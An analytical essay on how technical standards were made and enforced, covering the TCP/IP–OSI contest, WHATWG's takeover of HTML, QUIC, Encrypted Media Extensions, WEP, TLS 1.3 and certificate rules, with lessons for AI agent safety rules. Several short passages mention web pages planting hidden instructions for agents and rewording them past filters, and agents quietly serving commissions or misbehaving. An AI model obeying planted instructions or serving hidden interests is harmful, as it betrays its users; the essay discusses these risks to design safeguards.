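The internet then grew so fast that its engineers expected to run out of addresses. At a meeting of the internet's technical leaders in January 1991, one view was that they should let TCP/IP "strangle in its success" and switch to OSI, according to *Towards the Future Internet Architecture*. In 1992 the Internet Activities Board, a small group of senior engineers, recommended basing IP's replacement on an OSI protocol called CLNP. The proposal caused an uproar at the IETF meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that July. The meeting drew a record 675 people, according to an attendee's *Boston IETF report* (1992).

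David Clark of MIT, a leading internet engineer, spoke on the fourth day. His slides, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992), described OSI as the standards elephant of yesterday and the IETF as the elephant of today. Clark asked how a growing community should manage change, and listed the tradeoffs: an open process lets everyone be heard but a closed one makes progress, and a quick process keeps up with reality but a slow one leaves time to think. The slide ended with "We reject: kings, presidents and voting" and "We believe in: rough consensus and running code".

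Most of the talk was a warning, though people usually quote the phrase as a boast. On the next slide, Clark wrote that the IETF was good at responding to short-term reality, building things that work and "calling bad stuff bad". He thought it was bad at setting long-term direction and adapting its processes to its size.

IEEE Spectrum presents the revolt as prejudice against anything from OSI. Dave Crocker, who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, called this a gross mischaracterisation. He wrote to the Internet History mailing list that CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning on its merits, and that people objected because the board had picked it before the community finished comparing the candidates (Crocker, 2013). Later events support his account. By the following spring, a selection committee had chosen members of the board and the steering group for the first time (IETF, 1993),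 and attendees could see working demonstrations of the rival proposals.

One of the rivals, TUBA, was based on CLNP and had its own IETF working group. The IETF chose another, SIPP, which became version 6 of the Internet Protocol (IPv6). Brian Carpenter had argued for TUBA. In a later thread on the same mailing list, *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Carpenter (2026) described the choice as a community decision with a "pretty rough" consensus. The only outside pressure he knew of came from governments and favoured OSI.

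OSI was already failing by then. Carpenter, an OSI advocate, had received a standing ovation in 1989 for a talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?" Two years later Louis Pouzin, the French engineer who designed the datagram, observed that official policies always recommended OSI, but companies found it easier and quicker to use proprietary networks or connect their systems with TCP/IP. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the de facto standard, and the US government had dropped its OSI requirement.

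### Speed and working code

OSI's own supporters thought it was too slow, and the dates partly bear them out.

| | TCP/IP | OSI |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 1973 | 1977 |
| First major standard published | 1980, by the Defense Department | 1984, the seven-layer model |
| Compulsory use begins | January 1983, on the ARPANET | August 1990, in US federal purchases |
| Time from start to compulsory use | About 10 years | About 13 years |

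OSI became compulsory more than seven years after TCP/IP did, but work on it had also started four years later. TCP/IP was not quick to develop either. Formal bodies were not always slow. The CCITT published X.25 only a year after rejecting the datagram proposal. The telephone companies that dominated the CCITT largely agreed on what they wanted, whereas OSI's members did not.

In the thread, Dave Crocker (2026) attributed the difference to urgency and working habits. Internet engineers wanted something running as soon as possible and worked steadily by email, while OSI's committees worked at occasional long meetings.

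The evidence for working code is better. By November 1981, several hosts were already running TCP/IP, and Postel could list mistakes that programs had made, such as not checking incoming data for damage or not putting it back in order. He told implementers to expect further small changes as they learned how the protocols performed. ARPA also paid researchers at Berkeley to build TCP/IP into their version of Unix, so universities that installed that version also got the protocols.

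Engineers implemented OSI too. DEC began moving its own network products to it in 1987, according to the Computer History Museum. Marshall Rose, another engineer who had implemented it, told an IETF plenary that OSI was "road kill in motion" and got a standing ovation, as a participant recalled in *The Great Debate* (2026), another thread on the list. Dave Crocker, Rose's employer at the time, replied that Rose's appearance had been carefully arranged. The more important difference was when engineers wrote the code. Crocker's understanding is that internet engineers, unlike OSI's committees, built prototypes while they wrote their specifications, so they could correct mistakes before the text was final.

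Running code did not settle every choice, though. In the contest to replace IP, CLNP was already a published ISO standard, while SIPP was still a proposal. Carpenter recalled that neither was fully worked out, but that it was much clearer how SIPP would fit into the existing internet. And in 1975, the telephone companies used lack of testing as an argument against the researchers who went on to build the internet.

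### Free documents and simpler designs

Anyone could read the internet's specifications, including drafts, for free. Companies that wanted to use OSI had to buy paper copies from ISO, one at a time. Dave Crocker argued that free documents brought the internet's protocols far more outside review, and he remembered meeting strangers around the world who had read the documents.

The price of documents can't have mattered much to IBM or DEC, which spent far more on building the products. It probably mattered more to students, universities and small firms, and free software was worth more to them than free documents. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that TCP/IP was something "you just have to load", while OSI was more complete but expensive.

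Access to the code had depended on a decision by its sponsor, ARPA. Steve Crocker (2026), who worked at ARPA until 1974 and is not Dave Crocker, recalled in the thread that ARPA's contracts put no limits on sharing results. When BBN, the company that built the ARPANET's switches, tried to keep its code from a possible competitor, he made sure that anyone who wanted it could have it. Free access therefore resulted partly from public funding, and this case can't be used to estimate their effects separately.

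Simplicity is also hard to separate from other causes, because OSI became complicated for political reasons. Its computer engineers wanted datagrams and its telecom engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the standards included both. Dave Crocker said that OSI took the union of everybody's wish lists and the internet took the intersection. His example was OSI's email system, X.400, in which an address had to name the company that carried the message. People printed business cards with several long addresses that differed only in that field.

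Network management, the software that operators use to monitor their equipment, followed the same pattern. Partridge withdrew his design, one of three candidates, to end the dispute. Engineers then immediately standardised a slightly improved version of a simple existing protocol and labelled OSI's fuller one as the option for the future, according to a 2026 exchange between Partridge and Crocker. Partridge wrote that people already doubted the OSI protocol would ever be ready.

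John Day, who worked on both projects, disputes that the simpler designs were better. In the same thread, Day (2026) argued that the IETF repeatedly chose cautious, flawed solutions when people already knew better ones, and that plenty of money and ever faster computers made up for the mistakes. If he is right, simplicity helped TCP/IP spread in the 1980s but left later engineers with problems to fix.

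### Public money and the installed base

The US government paid for every line and switch of the ARPANET, according to Steve Crocker. The IETF's *Proceedings of the Twenty-Fourth Internet Engineering Task Force* (1992) show four federal agencies still sponsoring its meeting in the year of the revolt. Governments also supported OSI, and in more countries, but in a different way. ARPA paid people to write the TCP/IP software, installed it on a network they already used, and then cut off the old protocol. The later OSI mandate required agencies to buy compatible products but gave them little reason to use those products while the people they communicated with were on TCP/IP.

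This comparison is the case's best evidence about mandates. ARPA's mandate worked on a few hundred machines whose owners had finished software, relays for the transition and a sponsor who controlled the switches. The purchasing rule had none of these advantages and failed, even though it covered the whole federal government.

Noel Chiappa, another internet engineer, thought Russell's article was pretty accurate but too focused on procedure. He wrote to the mailing list that TCP/IP's head start in deployment was "really a Big Deal" because people on a bigger network can communicate with more people (Chiappa, 2013). A network of *n* hosts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that can exchange data. If the ARPANET grew from 200 hosts to 250, as Postel had forecast for 1982, a 25% increase in hosts would raise the number of pairs by 56%, from 19,900 to 31,125. A newcomer therefore has a reason to join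 the larger network even if the smaller one has a better design.

But if the installed base alone had decided the contest, IBM should have won. Its proprietary network system, launched in 1974, was dominant in large companies for decades, according to the Computer History Museum. TCP/IP's users in the 1980s were mostly researchers, and the internet's publicly funded backbone did not carry commercial traffic until 1992. TCP/IP's head start mattered because competing manufacturers could also all adopt it without depending on IBM.

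### Incumbents inside OSI

OSI's participants had good reason to fight, since the US market for computer communications grew from $46 million in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988, according to IEEE Spectrum. Bachman foresaw the problem in a 1978 talk, when he asked his audience to imagine getting ten competing computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations to agree on anything in the foreseeable future. Day, a member of the American delegation, remembered IBM's representatives skilfully exploiting quarrels among the others to protect IBM's business.

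This is close to the war of attrition in the economic models, except that the two camps often wrote both designs into the standard instead of waiting for one side to concede. This let the committee publish, but two suppliers could follow the same standard and still choose incompatible options.

Day believed that OSI was doomed once ISO decided to work with the CCITT, because the computer engineers and the telephone monopolies wanted opposite things. He also doubted that Europeans had an alternative, since the monopolies ran the networks and deregulation was not in sight. The ARPANET's designers never had to win over a telephone monopoly, because ARPA paid for the lines.

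Conflict among incumbents has the broadest support of the seven explanations. It accounts for much of OSI's delay and complexity, and witnesses from both camps describe it. But it does not explain why TCP/IP, rather than IBM's system, took OSI's place. The free working software and the community already using it explain that better, and public money paid for most of both.

### Was OSI the more open process?

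Russell objects to the popular story in which an open internet defeated a closed bureaucracy. ISO's rules gave every interested party the right to take part, and in his view this openness let in the conflicts that destroyed OSI. Cerf and Kahn, by contrast, worked with a small group of contractors in an environment they could control. One of his chapters is titled *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014). In his *Conclusion* (2014), Russell calls the internet's reputation as a decentralised meritocracy an "origin myth" that its advocates had established by the mid-1990s.

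Russell once thought differently. His 2006 article on Clark's phrase, *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*, used OSI mainly as a foil for the internet. OSI veterans then contacted him, including Day, who told him he had missed much of the story, and Russell went on to interview more of them.

As Andrew Sullivan (2026) summarizes the argument, OSI had to reconcile many parties with competing interests, while the internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department. In April 2026 Sullivan asked the mailing list what people who had been there thought of it.

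Steve Crocker replied that the first customers were the researchers themselves, and that this probably mattered more than having a single source of funds. They built the network for everyone to use eventually, but at first they were its only users. Dave Crocker objected that central funding doesn't mean central decisions. ARPA sometimes stepped in at important points, he wrote, but day to day the designers had to get very independent people to agree.

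Day mostly agreed with Russell. He compared ISO to a representative democracy that is deliberately slow, with several levels of committee so that every interest gets a hearing. When IBM blocked a piece of work there, he could sometimes get it moving by winning a formal vote, an advantage that people at the IETF tend to overlook. At the IETF, large companies could fill a room with their employees, and a small elite made the final decisions.

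The witnesses even disagree about who could take part in OSI. Dave Crocker remembered tight limits on participation, while Day wrote that joining the American committee only required showing up and then attending regularly. Both may be right, because a committee can be open to anyone and still exclude people who can't afford to travel to its meetings. OSI was more open to organised interests, which got a formal voice and a vote, while the internet's process was more open to engineers, any of whom could read a draft, comment on it and try it out.

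All these people took part in the dispute or have friends who did, and they wrote decades later. The documents suggest they are partly describing different periods. Postel's plan and the blocking of NCP support Russell's account of the years up to 1983, when one sponsor could set a deadline and enforce it. By 1992 the engineers could overrule their own leaders and reject the option that governments preferred, which fits Dave Crocker's account better.

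### What OSI left behind and what TCP/IP lacked

Several parts of OSI are still in use. X.509, the format of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, began in 1988 as part of the standards for OSI's directory service. Browser makers later imposed their own rules on the companies that issue certificates. LDAP, which many organisations use to look up staff accounts, started as a lighter way to reach an OSI directory from a small computer. Large internet providers still route traffic with IS-IS, an OSI protocol that engineers adapted for the internet. The formal committees produced useful designs, which lasted where people could separate them from the rest of OSI and use them with TCP/IP.

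The winning protocols had a serious security weakness. TCP/IP does not check whether a packet comes from its stated source address, and it encrypts nothing. In its early decades, people routinely sent passwords in readable form. Security took up a large part of Clark's 1992 talk. He called it "the problem we love to ignore" and summed up the plan at the time as leaving it to the computers at the edges of the network and praying.

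Clark also noted that most security bugs were in the programs, not the specifications, so better specifications alone would not remove them. He doubted that the IETF was equipped to deal with security, and questioned whether it could agree on how serious the danger was, rank it against other dangers, direct money to research and then stick to its plan. Building a working prototype does not settle these questions. It shows that a protocol does what its designers want, but not what an attacker could make it do.

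The same weakness affects a lesson some people drew from the internet's success. Russell cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who proposed a "procrastination principle" of waiting for problems to arise before solving them. Waiting can work for a missing feature, which somebody can add when users ask for it, but it works less well for a flaw in a protocol that millions of machines already depend on.

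IPv6 shows how hard it is to change such a protocol. The IETF defined it in 1996, four years after the revolt. In 2013 it carried about 1% of internet traffic, according to IEEE Spectrum, and in 2025 slightly under half of Google's users connected over it. A computer that has only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that has only the old version, so an early adopter had to run both and at first could reach almost nobody new. Networks also found ways to share old addresses among many devices, which made the change less urgent. In another thread, *IPv8* (2026), Dave Crocker remarked that changing infrastructure is costly compared with adding a layer on top.

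In the earlier formula for the average age of a rule, IPv6's drafting time is about four years and its adoption time is already thirty, so faster drafting would have made little difference. ARPA had blocked the old traffic on its own network, but nobody could do that on the later internet.

### What one case can prove

OSI had a formal process, the support of the largest companies and a government mandate, and it still lost to TCP/IP, so these are not enough to establish a standard. But formal committees can produce lasting standards, as the survival of X.509 shows.

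The case can't show how much each advantage contributed to TCP/IP's success, because TCP/IP had them all at once. Measuring the effect of running code would require a project that had it but lacked ARPA's money, the free documents and the head start, and that competed against the same OSI. The case is also a poor sample, because people remember it for its lopsided outcome.

Even a complete explanation of why TCP/IP prevailed over OSI would apply better to message formats for AI agents than to safety rules. A host that joined the ARPANET could immediately reach all the others, but a company whose agents ask for confirmation before they spend money gets no similar benefit. It may lose customers to a competitor whose agents buy without asking. If all the competitors adopt the rule, each can still gain by quietly dropping it.

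Adopting TCP/IP was attractive but still took some compulsion, which ARPA provided by disabling the old protocol. A payment network could similarly refuse agents' purchases that lack the user's confirmation. Companies would then have to get that confirmation for their agents to buy anything.

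## Web standards: continuous editing and control by browser makers

ARPA could force a change on its network because it controlled the switches. Browser makers have similar power over the web, because a web page feature works only in browsers that support it. A consortium used to approve numbered editions of HTML, the language used to write web pages. Browser makers disliked the consortium's plans, wrote their own version and eventually took over the standard.

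### How HTML changed hands

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members are mostly companies and research institutions, published HTML 4.0 in December 1997 and closed the group that had written it, according to a W3C timeline (1999). After a workshop in May 1998, a new group began to rebuild HTML on XML, a stricter format for structured data. The new language, XHTML, required browsers to stop at a single syntax error, whereas older browsers tried to work around errors. Its planned successor, XHTML 2, would not have been compatible with existing pages, according to the web design magazine A List Apart.

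At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, so that people could build applications with it. The proposal lost a straw poll by 8 votes to 11, and a narrower version lost by 8 to 14 (W3C, 2004). Ian Hickson, then at Opera, wrote that all the browser makers present favoured some form of the idea but that other members easily outnumbered them. W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* also quotes Mozilla's Brendan Eich dismissing a web based on XHTML and related formats as a dream. Mozilla's browser had supported XHTML for years, so a lack of running code was not the problem.

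People from Apple, Mozilla and Opera then founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) and started drafting. W3C resumed work on HTML in March 2007 and soon adopted WHATWG's draft as its starting point, while a separate group continued with XHTML 2. W3C's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about the future of XHTML* (2009) announced that the XHTML 2 group would close.

In January 2011, WHATWG gave up on editions of HTML because demand for new features was so high that its editors could never call HTML5 complete, Hickson explained in *HTML is the new HTML5*. W3C still wanted a finished version and published it on 28 October 2014, more than seven years after resuming work on HTML. Participants had exchanged 45,000 messages to resolve 4,000 errors, ambiguities and controversies, according to Redmondmag's *HTML5 W3C Recommendation* (2014). W3C acknowledged in *Open Web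 Platform Milestone Achieved with HTML5 Recommendation* (2014) that HTML5 had already been in use for years. The formal process did bring royalty-free patent commitments from more than 60 companies, and the test collection grew to over 100,000 tests.

For several years, W3C and WHATWG published competing HTML standards. In December 2017, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla set up a Steering Group for WHATWG and gave it its own patent policy. In April 2018, all four opposed W3C's plan for a new version of the DOM, the interface through which a script reads and changes a page. W3C had hundreds of other members, but browsers did not implement its version, according to ZDNet's *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* (2019). In May 2019, W3C agreed to stop publishing its own HTML and DOM standards. Its members can still raise issues and write tests at WHATWG, and W3C can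 endorse WHATWG's dated drafts.

### From proposal to changed text

Anyone can propose a change to HTML on WHATWG's public issue tracker. Contributors pay no membership fee, but they or their employers must promise to license any relevant patents free of charge. WHATWG's *Workstream Policy* allows only an editor appointed by the Steering Group, or a deputy chosen by that editor, to change the text.

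The editor follows the criteria in WHATWG's *Working Mode* when changing a standard. A change that affects browsers needs support from the people who build them, and a new feature needs at least two implementers to support it. Because their support is not binding, WHATWG recommends that they also want to build the feature soon and that someone already be working on a prototype. The change should come with tests, and someone must file a bug report for every browser that fails them. At least one other person should review the change, and a major one typically stays open for comment for a week or more. The editor can then add it to the standard without a ballot.

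In March 2020, for example, van Kesteren (2020), the editor of the DOM standard, told a contributor that a proposed change looked good but still needed tests. He counted Firefox and Safari as supporters and asked for a Chrome engineer's opinion.

If contributors disagree, the editor picks the option that seems most likely to win support from several browsers. Participants can appeal to the Steering Group. A browser maker can also build something else, and the editor is then expected to make the text and the browsers match again, which WHATWG calls the "don't write fiction" rule.

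WHATWG keeps a permanent copy of the text after every change. About every six months, it publishes a Review Draft, which leaves out disputed passages and gives companies a fixed text to check for patents they might want to exclude.

### Tests that a machine can run

Browsers still changed slowly under continuous editing. In 2007, WHATWG changed its rule for how browsers should write out preformatted text. Opera adopted the change in 2012 and Firefox in 2016, but Firefox's engineers then found that it broke existing pages and reversed it. In the earlier formula for the age of a rule, drafting took almost no time, but adoption took nine years and then failed. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) lists this among several mishaps that led the group to ask for tests and bug reports.

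The tests go into a shared collection called Web Platform Tests, which also covers W3C's standards. A typical test is a small web page whose script performs an action and compares the result with what the standard requires. To test that clicking a ticked checkbox clears it, the script ticks the box, clicks it and reads its state. Every browser can run the same page, so an engineer gets a list of passes and failures without interpreting the standard again.

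The text of a web standard often changes only after browsers and tests have. *Modify WPTs to check for standards mode documents* (Freed, 2021) updated the shared tests to match a proposed change in how browsers display plain text and media files. Chrome's developers had made the change nine months earlier and found no compatibility problems, but the standard had not yet been updated.

WHATWG's evidence that tests help is a few examples and comments from people who work on the standards. One of them wrote that a browser maker could once take years to adopt a change or object to it, but that some changes now reached browser code before the standard's text. Nobody has published a measured comparison of delays before and after the new rule, but tests plausibly help, because a failing test gives a particular engineer something to fix.

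### HTTP/2 and QUIC

Google has put entire protocols into use before anyone else reviewed them. It makes the most popular browser and runs some of the busiest websites, so it can change both ends of a connection by itself. It did this with SPDY, which lets a browser fetch many parts of a page at once over a single connection, and with QUIC, which replaces TCP and sets up connections faster. The IETF later reworked both, turning SPDY into HTTP/2.

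| | SPDY and HTTP/2 | QUIC |
|---|---|---|
| Google announces the protocol | November 2009 | June 2013 |
| First use in Chrome | 2010 | 2013 |
| IETF begins work on a standard | 2012 | 2016 |
| IETF publishes the RFC | May 2015 | May 2021 |
| Time from first use to RFC | About 5 years | About 8 years |

People were using the protocols throughout this period, though these dates would look slow for a formal committee. In 2017, four years before the RFC, Google's engineers estimated that QUIC carried about 7% of internet traffic. Among desktop users, they had also measured 8% faster search responses and an 18% drop in the share of YouTube viewing time lost to interruptions.

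The IETF's review fixed a serious weakness in SPDY. SPDY compressed the information at the start of each request, including the cookies that keep people logged in. In 2012, two security researchers showed that an attacker could work out a cookie by adding guesses to requests and watching their size, because a correct guess compressed better. The IETF designed a different compression method for HTTP/2 that resists this attack. For QUIC, it replaced Google's encryption scheme with TLS 1.3, hid more of each packet from the networks that carry it, and separated the protocol from web traffic so that other applications could use it.

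Review also made prioritization worse. SPDY used eight priority levels to decide which parts of a page to send first. The IETF replaced them with a complicated tree of dependencies, which many browsers and servers used badly or not at all. In 2022 the IETF abandoned the tree and published a simpler scheme, again with eight levels.

The IETF could not agree to make encryption compulsory in HTTP/2. The makers of Chrome and Firefox supported only encrypted HTTP/2, so websites that wanted the faster protocol had to encrypt their traffic.

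Deploying QUIC early was fairly safe because Google could reverse it. In December 2015, Google found a bug that could, in rare cases, cause QUIC requests to be sent unencrypted. It switched QUIC off on all its servers until it had a fix, and browsers went back to the older protocol. An AI agent's maker can also withdraw a faulty payment feature, but that does not recover money the agent has already spent.

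### Few engines and many users

Every browser contains an engine that turns code into a visible page. Three major engines remain: Google's Blink, Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko. Edge, Opera, Brave and Samsung Internet use Blink, according to Digital Matters' *Browser Engines in 2026* (2026). Microsoft had its own engine when it joined WHATWG's Steering Group, but switched Edge to Blink in 2020.

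The two-implementer rule prevents Google from adding a feature to HTML on its own, but Chrome can still offer the feature. In 2017, Chrome introduced a way for web pages to control USB devices. Mozilla and Apple both rejected it as unsafe, but developers could still build on it for Chrome's users.

The recent removal of XSLT, a language that turns XML data into readable pages, shows how little say people other than browser makers have. In the summer of 2025, a Google engineer asked on WHATWG's tracker whether browsers should drop it. The old software libraries that process XSLT had repeatedly had severe security flaws, and only about 0.02% of page loads used it, according to *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* (Freed and Röttsches, 2025). Google's formal notice, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, recorded the makers of the other two browser engines as positive about the removal and web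 developers as negative. *Removing XSLT from the browser* (Tovey-Walsh, 2025) objected that the change would break thousands of pages belonging to the small software firm Saxonica alone, and that browsers were becoming a monoculture.

Chrome switched XSLT off for most users on 17 November 2026, about 15 months after its removal was proposed. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026) reports that this affected nine of the 36 sitemaps it checked. Only their appearance changed, since search engines read the underlying file. The harm may be greater for telecom equipment whose control screens depend on XSLT. A user told WebKit (2026) that many such devices could not be upgraded. Counting page loads gives little weight to a screen that an engineer opens twice a year, even if much depends on it. Google is offering exemptions until August 2027 and a browser extension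 that restores the function.

Eric Meyer, a veteran web developer, argued in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025) that Google did not act alone, because the other browser makers also wanted to stop maintaining XSLT. He conceded that the process is opaque to most outsiders. The removal protects everyone who uses Chrome, including people who have never heard of XSLT. A body that let every affected party block a change might have left the flaws in place.

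A right to object does not guarantee much influence either. At W3C, a council that rules on a formal objection must give written reasons, while WHATWG's Steering Group need not. Robertson (2026), in *A W3C council must give reasons*, counted ten completed councils. One upheld the objection, 278 days after it was registered. The count leaves out objections that W3C's staff settled earlier. Robertson prefers W3C's process, and once chose W3C for a former employer's sponsorship.

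When Hickson announced the living standard, a reader raised the problem of citing it in contracts, and an Opera employee answered that browser makers had no use for snapshots. WHATWG's frozen copies now let a contract refer to an exact text, but WHATWG discourages other standards bodies from citing them because old copies contain errors that it has since fixed. Lawmakers must therefore choose between a fixed text with known faults and a current one that browser companies can change. The US Justice Department chose a fixed text in April 2024, when it required state and local governments to follow version 2.1 of W3C's accessibility guidelines, although version 2.2 had been out for six months. MCP's dated versions are a compromise between a fixed text and one that can change at any time.

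### Encrypted Media Extensions

A standards body with many members and formal votes might counter the concentration of control among browser makers. W3C's work on Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), an interface for playing copy-protected video, tested this idea. Engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed EME in 2012. It lets a web page use a closed module in the browser to decrypt a film, which video sites had previously done with plug-ins such as Flash and Silverlight. Hickson, who was still editing HTML, called the proposal unethical.

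The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined W3C to oppose it. American law can make it illegal to bypass copy protection, even for someone looking for security flaws. The EFF proposed a compromise in which W3C's members would promise not to use such laws against security researchers or people who adapt video for disabled viewers. The proposal had a precedent in W3C's rule that members license patents freely, but the members did not agree on it.

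Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and W3C's director, approved EME in July 2017. The EFF forced a vote of W3C's members, who supported publication by 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions. W3C published the standard that September, and the EFF resigned. By then, all the major browsers had supported EME for about two years. Mozilla had added it reluctantly, for fear of losing users who wanted to watch Netflix.

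Berners-Lee's main defence was that browser makers would support copy protection whatever W3C decided, and that a module the browser could isolate was safer than a plug-in with access to the whole computer. W3C's review also improved users' privacy. The final standard requires an encrypted connection and a way for users to clear the identifiers the module creates. But small firms still depended on large ones, because W3C had standardised only the interface, and browser makers needed the owner's permission to use a module. In 2019, Google refused to license its module to Samuel Maddock, who was building a small open-source browser, after making him wait four months.

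EME went through a slow process with editions, formal objections and a ballot, so continuous editing did not cause the outcome. The objectors had five years to make their case, but they could not stop browsers from using the interface in the meantime.

### From faster standards to safer agents

These cases are good evidence that standards can keep pace with software when a few companies can automatically update most copies of it. As with TCP/IP, though, working software was not necessarily secure, and a browser could pass every XSLT test and still contain the security flaws.

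Some duties are difficult to turn into a test. *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026), a note from W3C's architecture group, sets out duties of protection, honesty and loyalty that browsers and similar software owe their users. W3C has not endorsed the note. Loyalty has no equivalent of the checkbox test, because an agent's hotel recommendation can look the same whether the agent is serving its user or earning a commission.

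Browser makers have nonetheless imposed safety measures quickly. They removed XSLT, insisted on encrypted HTTP/2 and enforced rules on the companies that issue certificates. In all three cases, much of the burden fell on others, such as website owners or certificate companies. The EFF's proposal on EME, which failed, would have limited what W3C's members, including the browser makers, could do. A rule that AI companies write for their own agents would also restrict those companies, so EME is the closer precedent.

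## Security standards under attack

Rules for AI agents have to work even when people try to defeat them. If a filter stops a web page from passing hidden instructions to an agent, the page's author can reword them and try again. Writers of security standards have dealt with such opponents for decades, so their experience is the closest precedent for agent safety. The precedent is imperfect because an encryption standard mostly protects users from outsiders, while a rule for agents must also hold when the agent itself misbehaves.

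### WEP and WPA

The first Wi-Fi standard, which the engineering association IEEE published in 1997, included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). WEP encrypted each packet of data by combining it with a stream of random-looking numbers, generated from the network's secret key and a 24-bit value that changed from packet to packet. Two packets encrypted with the same stream reveal information about each other, so the value should never repeat. But 24 bits allow only 16.8 million values, which a busy network could use up in about five hours. A device that picked values at random had an even chance of repeating one after about 4,800 packets.

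Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner described this and other flaws in early 2001. That August, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that some of the 24-bit values leaked the key itself. Within weeks, another team had recovered the key of a real network, and anyone could download a program that did the same.

An IEEE group was already working on a replacement but didn't finish until June 2004. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade association that certifies Wi-Fi products, took the parts of the group's draft that were ready and named them Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA). It certified the first WPA products in April 2003, 20 months after the attack on the key and 14 months before the full standard.

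The full standard relied on AES, a much stronger cipher that many existing Wi-Fi chips could not run. WPA kept the old cipher but gave every packet a fresh key, replaced the 24-bit value with a 48-bit counter and added a check against tampering. Manufacturers could therefore deliver it to many old devices as a software update. The tampering check was weak because old chips lacked the power to run a better one. The designers knew this, so they made the network shut down for a minute if two forged packets arrived within 60 seconds. An attacker could abuse this to knock a network offline, but could no longer make thousands of guesses.

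WPA worked as a stopgap. The first practical attack on its encryption came in November 2008 and could decrypt only short packets. By then, the Wi-Fi Alliance had required the full standard in newly certified products for more than two years.

WEP stayed in use much longer than it should have. In 2005, thieves broke into the network of the American retailer TJX through a shop's WEP-protected Wi-Fi and eventually stole at least 45.7 million card numbers. The payment-card industry's security standard let shops keep existing WEP networks until June 2010, almost nine years after researchers showed how to recover the key.

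### TLS 1.3

For years, the IETF published versions of its encryption protocol TLS and repaired them after researchers found attacks. With TLS 1.3, the working group turned to what a doctoral thesis, *An analysis of the transport layer security protocol*, calls "analysis-prior-to-deployment". Academics built mathematical models of the drafts and searched them for attacks before the standard was final. The first draft appeared in April 2014, draft 28 in March 2018 and the final RFC that August.

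Cas Cremers and three colleagues tested a planned feature that would let a server ask a client to prove its identity after a connection had begun. They used a program that explores the possible sequences of messages, including those an attacker might send. They found that an attacker between the two could forward the client's proof to the server and pose as the client. The working group changed the design, and nobody had to update a device because the feature was not yet in use.

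A security proof covers only what its model includes. In 2005, researchers proved that devices using the full Wi-Fi standard agree on a key securely. In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick a device into installing the same key twice. This reset the packet counter, so the device encrypted new data with a keystream it had already used, much as in WEP. The proof correctly showed that the key stayed secret, but it did not cover when a device installs the key.

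The last long delay to TLS 1.3 came from equipment its developers didn't control. A browser starts a connection by sending the newest version of TLS it supports, and the server should reply with the newest version they both support. Some servers instead closed the connection when they didn't recognise the version, a mistake that had no effect until a new version came out. Nick Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* explains that when TLS 1.2 arrived, browser makers worked around this by having browsers retry with older and older versions, down to SSL 3.0 from the 1990s. An attacker could force these retries by faking connection failures, and in October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that could read data protected by SSL 3.0.

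Chrome and Firefox had removed the retries by 2016. In later tests, more than 3% of servers dropped connections that offered TLS 1.3, so the working group made the protocol's opening message look like TLS 1.2 and put the real version number in an extension. This worked with most servers but not with the firewalls and filters that companies and mobile networks use to inspect traffic. In a trial that began in February 2017, 7.7% of Chrome's TLS 1.3 connections to Gmail failed, compared with 1.7% for TLS 1.2.

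Engineers at Google and Facebook spent months testing more ways to make TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2, mainly by restoring fields that the new version had dropped as useless. Failures fell to the same level as for TLS 1.2, and the changes went into draft 22. Chrome turned TLS 1.3 on by default in March 2018, about 13 months after the disappointing trial began. TLS 1.3's share of connections to Cloudflare's websites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to 5 or 6% within a few months.

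Sullivan borrows Google engineer Adam Langley's comparison of unused flexibility in a protocol to a door hinge that rusts shut. The remedy is to keep using that flexibility. Under a scheme called GREASE, browsers add meaningless values to their opening messages. A server that can't ignore unknown values then fails straight away, while its programmers can still fix it.

In 2016, a group representing large American banks asked the TLS 1.3 working group to keep an older way of exchanging keys, which let banks decrypt their own internal traffic for monitoring. The working group refused because the same method would let anyone who later stole a server's key read traffic recorded earlier. But a working group can't stop its opponents from turning to another standards body. Two years later ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant of TLS 1.3 that gave companies what the banks had wanted.

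### The CA/Browser Forum

A web certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site's name. Browsers and operating systems contain lists of trusted authorities, and browsers show a warning if a site's certificate comes from anyone else. A careless authority can therefore endanger visitors to any website, including sites that have never dealt with it.

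Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. To pass, a ballot needs yes votes from at least two-thirds of the authorities and more than half of the browser makers that vote. Abstentions don't count, and at least one member of each group must vote yes.

Browser makers and certificate authorities argued for years about how long a certificate may last. Browser makers wanted shorter lifetimes because a domain can change hands or a key can leak after the authority has made its checks, and browsers don't reliably find out when an authority revokes a certificate. In 2017, 24 of 25 authorities voted against a maximum of about one year. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), all seven browser makers voted for a similar limit, but the proposal failed because only 11 of 31 authorities supported it.

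Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, explained why Entrust, one of the authorities that voted no, opposed the proposal. He wrote that it addressed hypothetical problems and lacked a comprehensive security analysis. He also cited a survey by DigiCert, another authority, in which 81% of the customers who responded opposed the change and 70% had no automation for replacing certificates. The authorities were defending their customers' convenience, but website owners would bear most of the cost, and nobody had measured the benefit.

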